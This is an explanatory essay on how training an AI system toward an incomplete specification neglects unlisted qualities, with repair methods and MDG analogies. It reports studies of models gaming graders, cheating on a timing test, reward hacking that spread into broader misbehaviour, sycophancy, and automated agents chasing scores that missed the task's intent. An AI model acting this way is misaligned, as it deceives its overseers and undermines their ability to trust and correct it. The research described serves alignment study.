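| Earlier version | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Later version | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The difference matters more than either rate alone, because the many documents about honesty seem to have made both copies of the earlier model more honest. The later version responded much more to what it believed about the grader, and it was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

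Højmark and colleagues got a similar result with harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents gave users and developers conflicting preferences and left out the grader, the results stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the training did not simply make the model more obedient to everyone. In another experiment, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 in a version of it trained to cheat on tests.

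This could make neglect worse, though none of it is neglect in itself. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ, their measure of how far evaluation drives behaviour, by comparing how a model behaves with and without evaluation. Højmark and colleagues measured something close to this and found that it grew during training. In the earlier example with two equally valuable qualities, raising λ from ½ to ¾ would cut the effort spent on the omitted quality from 2 of 10 units to about 0.6.

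That step is speculative. Højmark and colleagues measured choices between conflicting instructions, not how a model spreads its effort when nobody has expressed a preference. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training would be enough, because a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants will score well in that training too.

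### Unlisted qualities that held up

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that reinforcement learning mostly did not shape how Gemini models behave. The company's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, had expected it to shape much of their behavior. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good example answers. They then compared these versions with the production models, which had also gone through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

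The two sets of models scored very similarly on tests of moral dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, and behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. This comparison is close to the experiment that was impossible for the MDGs. The result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning generally weakens whatever it doesn't reward.

This finding is less decisive than it looks, because Google may have rewarded safety in the later stages. In that case these qualities were targets, and their survival is little evidence that qualities left off the list would survive too. The team also does not extend the finding to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

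One of the tests concerns where cheating comes from. The models had to speed up a program while a timing script they could not edit measured the result. The versions without reinforcement learning cheated about as often as the production models. A researcher who tested only the production models might have blamed reinforcement learning for cheating that was already present without it. Reinforcement learning could still have caused the cheating indirectly, if the fine-tuning examples came from older models trained with it. OpenAI says its own fine-tuning examples come from both people and existing models, but whether this explains Gemini's cheating is unknown.

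Training can also damage qualities it doesn't target, even when they don't compete with the targets for effort. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarise research at Anthropic on models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in settings unrelated to coding. A habit that earned reward on one kind of task had spread to others.

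Good habits should be able to spread in the same way, but there is much less evidence that they do. The best candidate comes from *Rubric Dropout*, where rewards on one set of questions at first improved answers to kinds of questions that the training did not include, though these gains shrank as training continued. The gains were on unfamiliar questions, not on qualities that the rubrics left out, so they only partly match the case of skilled care at birth, which seems to have prevented stillbirths that no MDG counted.

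## How to revise a specification when neglect becomes visible

Developers train an AI system towards a specification, which may be a reward function, a grading rubric or a document on how the system should behave. When a quality missing from the specification starts to suffer, adding it can move the neglect to whatever is still missing. A more careful revision has five steps: detect the neglect, identify its kind, choose a repair, check what will be neglected next, and schedule the next review.

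### Detecting neglect

The most direct way to detect neglect is with a held-out measure, which developers watch but never reward. In June 2025 OpenAI updated its o4-mini model to improve the length of its answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company began to withdraw the update less than a week later because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags, which tracking answer length alone would have missed.

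Detecting neglect achieves little unless somebody has the authority to act on it. The water tests that WHO and UNICEF ran in 2004 and 2005 revealed neglect under the MDGs, but the official indicator stayed the same until the SDGs replaced it.

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. In March 2026 OpenAI changed the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant after feedback from users, and noted that such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". But complaints are a biased sample. People seldom complain about flattery, and people affected by a system they don't use may have nowhere to complain.

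Both kinds of evidence need a baseline. Developers should run their held-out measures before reinforcement learning begins, because the problem behind a poor score afterwards may predate the training. Google DeepMind's team avoided wrongly blaming reinforcement learning when it found that Gemini models cheated on a timing task about as often without it.

### Diagnosing the fault

Neglect can come from an omission, a poor indicator or a wrong weight. Developers can often tell which by making one quality of an answer worse, then grading it again. Wang and Huang suggest such experiments for graders whose inner workings developers cannot inspect.

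If the score stays the same, the fault is an omission when the specification omits the quality, and a poor indicator when the specification includes it. For example, contaminating a protected well would not have changed a country's figure for "improved" water. If the score falls but other parts of the reward easily make up for the loss, the quality's weight is probably wrong. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy fits this case, since a new signal seems to have outweighed one that had been limiting flattery.

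The wrong diagnosis can lead to a useless or harmful repair. The MDGs already had a target on safe water, but its statistic was bad, so they did not need a second target. Putting more weight on that statistic would have given governments even more reason to install wells without testing them.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent divides twelve units of effort among three items, each worth the square root of the effort it gets. Only the first is on the target list, and the agent gives each of the other two half weight. The items get 8, 2 and 2 units, for a total of 5.66. An even split would be worth 6.

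If the developers also list the second item, the agent gives the three items 5.33, 5.33 and 1.33 units of effort. Total worth rises to 5.77, so the revision helps overall. But the third item loses a third of its effort, even though nobody decided to cut it.

The overall gain also depends on the third item being no more valuable than the others. If it is really worth 1.45 times as much as each of them, and the agent still divides its effort the same way, the loss on the third item cancels the gain on the rest.

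Other repairs give different results:

| Repair | Effort on each item | Total worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 2, 2 | 5.66 |
| List the second item | 5.33, 5.33, 1.33 | 5.77 |
| List the second item and hold the third where it is | 5, 5, 2 | 5.89 |
| Halve the influence of the original list | 5.65, 3.18, 3.18 | 5.94 |
| List only the second and third items, and stop when all three are level | 4, 4, 4 | 6 |

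Listing all three items would also give the ideal split, but developers can't list a quality that they have not thought of.

### Adding items and replacing indicators

Adding an item works when developers know what is missing and can measure it, but one measure may not be enough. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to train known failures out of language models. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing. When the team had a single test to improve on, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. On two other prompt injection tests, the same method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9 per cent on the other.

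Chen and colleagues therefore normally scored three to five tests at once and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80, 80 and 0 per cent of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 53 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. This stops a model from making up for a difficult item with easy ones, as models did under the rubrics that Xia and colleagues studied. But a single test that nobody can improve brings the whole score to zero. Chen and colleagues had to change the formula when they scored ten kinds of behaviour together.

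Replacing a poor indicator helps the listed item but not the omitted ones. Suppose two of the eight units spent on the first item in the example raise its statistic without improving the item, which lowers total worth to 5.28. A better indicator could bring the total back to 5.66, but the other two items would still get 2 units each.

A new indicator also breaks the series of past figures, and its data may be harder to collect. Reporting the old and new indicators together for a while solves the first problem. UNICEF's figures for 2015 use both definitions of safe water, so readers can see how much the new definition changed the results.

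Correcting the weight given to a measure takes the least work, because the measure already exists. But a small change in weights can reverse which of two answers a model ranks higher, so even a minor correction needs a full set of tests afterwards.

### Weakening the incentive

Holmstrom and Milgrom advised that when part of a job cannot be measured, the measurable part should be rewarded less. For an AI system, this means giving the evaluation less influence over behaviour relative to the values the model has already absorbed. In the table, halving that influence raises the weight of both omitted items from ½ to ¾. This is better than listing the second item, and it also protects items that nobody has identified.

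Weakening the incentive usually reduces total effort. If effort fell by more than about 6 per cent, developers would have done better to list the second item, and if it fell by more than about 9 per cent, even changing nothing would have been better. The repair also depends on the model having absorbed reasonable values, because those values now have more influence on what it does.

Developers can apply the same idea after training. Some systems write several answers and choose the one with the highest proxy reward, and the more answers they write, the stronger the selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a theoretical argument that this selection inevitably leads to reward hacking, and an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing the selection strength. Developers still need a trusted measure of quality to tell whether that strength is right.

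Wang and Huang claim that wider coverage and better absorbed values are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. In the example, the two are closer to substitutes. Listing the second item adds 0.12 to total worth at the original strength of incentive, but only 0.01 once the developers have halved that strength. Wang and Huang's own formula implies the same, because in it thin coverage does more harm when evaluation drives more of the behaviour. A developer with a limited budget may therefore need only one of the two repairs.

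### Treating the reward as evidence of intent

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat its reward as evidence of what its designers want, rather than as the definition of it. In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it where there is no lava and forgets to penalise lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may later drive through lava.

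The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind:

probability of the written reward, given the true one ∝ exp(β·V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that setting, and β is how good the robot assumes the designer to be at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards could have led the designer to write this one. Where there is no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so the robot has to treat both as possible.

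The cautious robot then plans for the worst of the plausible rewards. Suppose that it loses 1 point per step, a route across one square of lava takes 4 steps, and a detour takes 8. The direct route loses 4 points if lava is harmless, or 104 if lava carries a 100-point penalty. The detour loses 8 points either way, so the robot takes it.

In simulations, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The robot then had a harder inference to make, because the reward it inferred had to be a weighted sum of the sensor readings and still account for behaviour planned on the sorted map.

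The drawback of the robot's caution is that it avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expected robots would have to ask their designers follow-up questions. The calculations also require solving a planning problem many times, which was practical in a small grid but is much harder in a complex environment. The true reward, or something close to it, also has to be among the possibilities the robot considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the same core assumption about designers and also has to start from a set of possible rewards.

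Inverse reward design works better for omissions that arise because a situation is new than for those that arise because designers could not measure something. Secondary schools existed in 2001, so an agent applying this method to the MDGs might conclude that the drafters placed little value on them. To avoid that mistake, the agent would need to know which lists the drafters could realistically have written.

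### Updating the reward through repeated feedback

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a fixed, incomplete reward can do unlimited harm, but that designers can get steady improvement by changing the reward as they go. At each review, the designers list the items where a little more effort would do the most good. For a while, any gain in the reward is then a real gain. Once the agent has changed conditions enough that different items belong on the list, the designers write a new one.

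In the example, the designers would list the second and third items and drop the first. The agent then moves effort away from the first item, and total worth reaches 6 when each item has 4 units. No list of two items can improve on that, so the designers should stop the agent then. If they let it finish, the first item falls to 1.33 units and total worth drops back to 5.77.

The guarantee rests on demanding conditions:

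- The agent must not waste anything. It may lower an unlisted item only to raise a listed one. Without this condition, the designers' safest choice is to switch the agent off immediately.
- The designers must know how much every item matters at the current margin, including the unlisted ones.
- The agent must change things slowly compared with the time between reviews.
- The agent must not interfere when the designers change its reward or switch it off.

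Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that keeps every unlisted item exactly where it is. Any gain in a suitable reward is then a real gain. In the table, listing the second item is then worth 5.89 instead of 5.77, because the third item keeps its 2 units. If the designers repeat the process with a different pair of items each time, they approach the ideal split. But an agent can hardly protect an item nobody has identified. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version to remain hard to build.

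### Checking what loses next

A repair can accidentally damage something it wasn't meant to change. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers in two settings. The change unintentionally also reduced the time in a third setting, Extended, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI restored Extended's thinking time on 4 February.

The study by Chen and colleagues is a larger test of what repairs cost. It covered ten failures:

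- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about half an hour on one GPU.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods generally did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outscored the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures the researchers addressed, although the researchers had no chance to refine their ideas.

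Besides the failure in question, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow detailed instructions. They rejected a method if the model got clearly worse at any of these. Instruction-following scores still fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points in the reward hacking case.

These methods passed the check because it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points in instruction-following. Any one of the smaller drops might be chance, but all ten results were drops, which would happen about once in a thousand tries if rises and drops were equally likely. The real odds are less extreme because the ten cases used only five original models, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation. With 800 test prompts instead of 200, the check could reliably catch drops about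 half as large, and pooling the ten results would require no new tests.

In their ten main experiments, Chen and colleagues did not check whether fixing one failure made the other nine worse. They addressed this in separate runs on two larger models, where agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. Only deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty clearly appear on both lists of ten. On the smaller of the two models, 116 of 340 attempts improved all ten behaviours, so the behaviours did not compete much with one another.

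Safety scores did compete with helpfulness, because a model that refuses more requests, even harmless ones, looks safer on nearly every test. Chen and colleagues expected this and rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. Of the 73 attempts they rejected on the smaller model, 69 failed this check. The highest-scoring of those 69 had a safety score of 48, compared with 22 for the best attempt that passed. Without the check, the agents' search would have favoured a less helpful model.

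Developers can look for what will be neglected next in the same way, by asking what a model could most easily sacrifice to raise the new score. That would probably be brevity under a rubric that rewards thoroughness, and willingness to answer under a penalty on false statements.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and that the study left out failures such as political bias. The study also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That may be the most important gap, because later training towards a different list could undo them.

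The ten failures are also a favourable case because each already had tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on hard-to-judge tasks can look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that, in three case studies at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, the scores agents pursued often did not reflect the task's intent.

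### Why held-out measures wear out

A held-out measure is useful because it stands in for many things that nobody rewards. In the worked example, the second and third items both start with 2 units, so a measure of the second is a good guide to the third. Once developers list the second item, it gets 5.33 units and the third gets 1.33. The measure may still record the second item accurately, but it is now a misleading guide to everything else. Similarly, in Google's training run, pressure on a model's written reasoning made that reasoning a worse record of the model's shortcuts.

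Using a measure to choose between models can make it less reliable, even if no model trains on it. Suppose five models are equally good and a test scores each with a typical random error of 5 points. The highest score will on average be about 6 points too high. If developers pick the model with that score, they can't also use the score as an unbiased estimate of its quality. Chen and colleagues used their held-out tests to choose between leading methods, so they relied on the simulated conversations for the final test of the chosen methods.

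In those conversations, the original model got 7.5 on the audit for deception, where lower is safer, while a method in the middle of the agents' ranking got 5.4 and the top method got 5.7. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top apparently did not reduce deception any further, although four methods are too few to be sure. When a rewarded score rises but results on a fresh test do not improve, that is a good sign that it is time to stop optimising.

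Later in the study, Chen and colleagues made the conversations the target. Claude Sonnet 5 used them to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The version that Anthropic released closed 72 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the earlier audits, because Claude Sonnet 5 was now working to raise the same score that the researchers reported.

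Developers need a supply of replacement measures, because once a measure enters the reward or starts to decide which model they release, they should count it as listed and find a new one. Chen and colleagues required each held-out test to check for the same underlying fault as the rewarded tests, but in a different setting. They also used the operating system to keep the agents from accessing the data, and never mentioned the test in the agents' instructions.

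Drawing new questions at each review is safer than rotating a few familiar tests, because repeated selection eventually fits a model to every test in the rotation. Another model can also invent new scenarios, as in the simulated conversations. New questions make results harder to compare over time, but running the old and new tests together once, on the same models, shows how to convert scores between them.

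### Rules with stated purposes

A specification can also include the reasons for its rules, to guide a model when no rule applies. This resembles inverse reward design, except that the designers state their intentions, so the model has less to infer.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. According to OpenAI, the order since September 2025 has been Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline, and nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation. The document also contains broad principles for situations its rules don't name. A model acting as an agent should stay within an agreed scope, as a consultant would. It should also limit and disclose side effects and prefer reversible steps, which is a practical way of leaving unlisted items alone.

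Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on reasons. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute bans, such as on help with bioweapons. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes the 84-page document as an attempt to instil values by discussing the reasons for them with Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic makes the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all other guidance consistent with it, which helps to settle conflicts between narrower instructions.

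The companies have revised their documents in different ways. OpenAI has made frequent additions:

| Date | Main changes to the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | New order of authority; principles for agents |
| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; a section on protecting users' ties to other people |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | More on teenagers' relationships with the assistant; false premises; a section on being clear about abilities and limits; removal of outdated guidance |

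Most of these changes correct omissions. For an earlier version of its specification, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It made some changes as a result but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it with a new one in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to new situations. Anthropic responded by thoroughly explaining its intentions and the reasons behind them, as it describes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). It concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match those intentions.

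The evidence that models can understand unstated purposes is stronger than the evidence that they act on them. Arbel and Hoffman's models predicted most hidden contract terms, but did much worse when the parties had wanted something unusual. Stating reasons should help most in these unusual cases, because a model can't guess the purpose from convention, but Arbel and Hoffman's result does not isolate that effect. Different models can also interpret the same rules differently, so adding reasons may not make their behaviour uniform.

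Stating a purpose does not ensure that a model will act on it. Later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader over OpenAI's leadership, and GPT-4o became sycophantic although the Model Spec discouraged it. A fair test of whether stating purposes helps would be to train two copies of a model on the same rules, give only one the reasons for them, and compare how the copies behave in situations the rules do not cover.

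Until such tests are common, revising the document only partly fixes the neglect. According to Azar, Anthropic uses its constitution to create training examples and rank answers, so changing the text can affect Claude's behaviour. But if developers add a principle without changing the graders and release tests, the new principle is much like an MDG target without an indicator.

### Setting the next review

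The MDGs' only substantial amendment came about halfway through their period, and the SDGs' 2025 review came too late to add indicators that needed several years of work. Both lists would have benefited from a review early enough for governments to respond.

Fixed review dates suit AI systems less well, because a model can change more in one training run than a school system does in ten years. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, the right interval between reviews depends on how fast the agent changes its environment. Developers could therefore hold a review after a set amount of training, before each release, and whenever they add a tool or a new reward signal.

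Developers should also decide in advance how far a held-out measure may fall before training stops, and who can stop it. When a launch is close, a limit agreed beforehand is harder to dismiss than the unease of a few testers. Some testers were uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Developers can also use reviews to remove items, as OpenAI did with guidance written for older models. A shorter list leaves more room for whatever is now most neglected. But an item may be secure only because it is on the list, as measles vaccination was in countries where few children still died of measles. When developers drop an item, they can keep its old test as a held-out measure and see whether performance falls.
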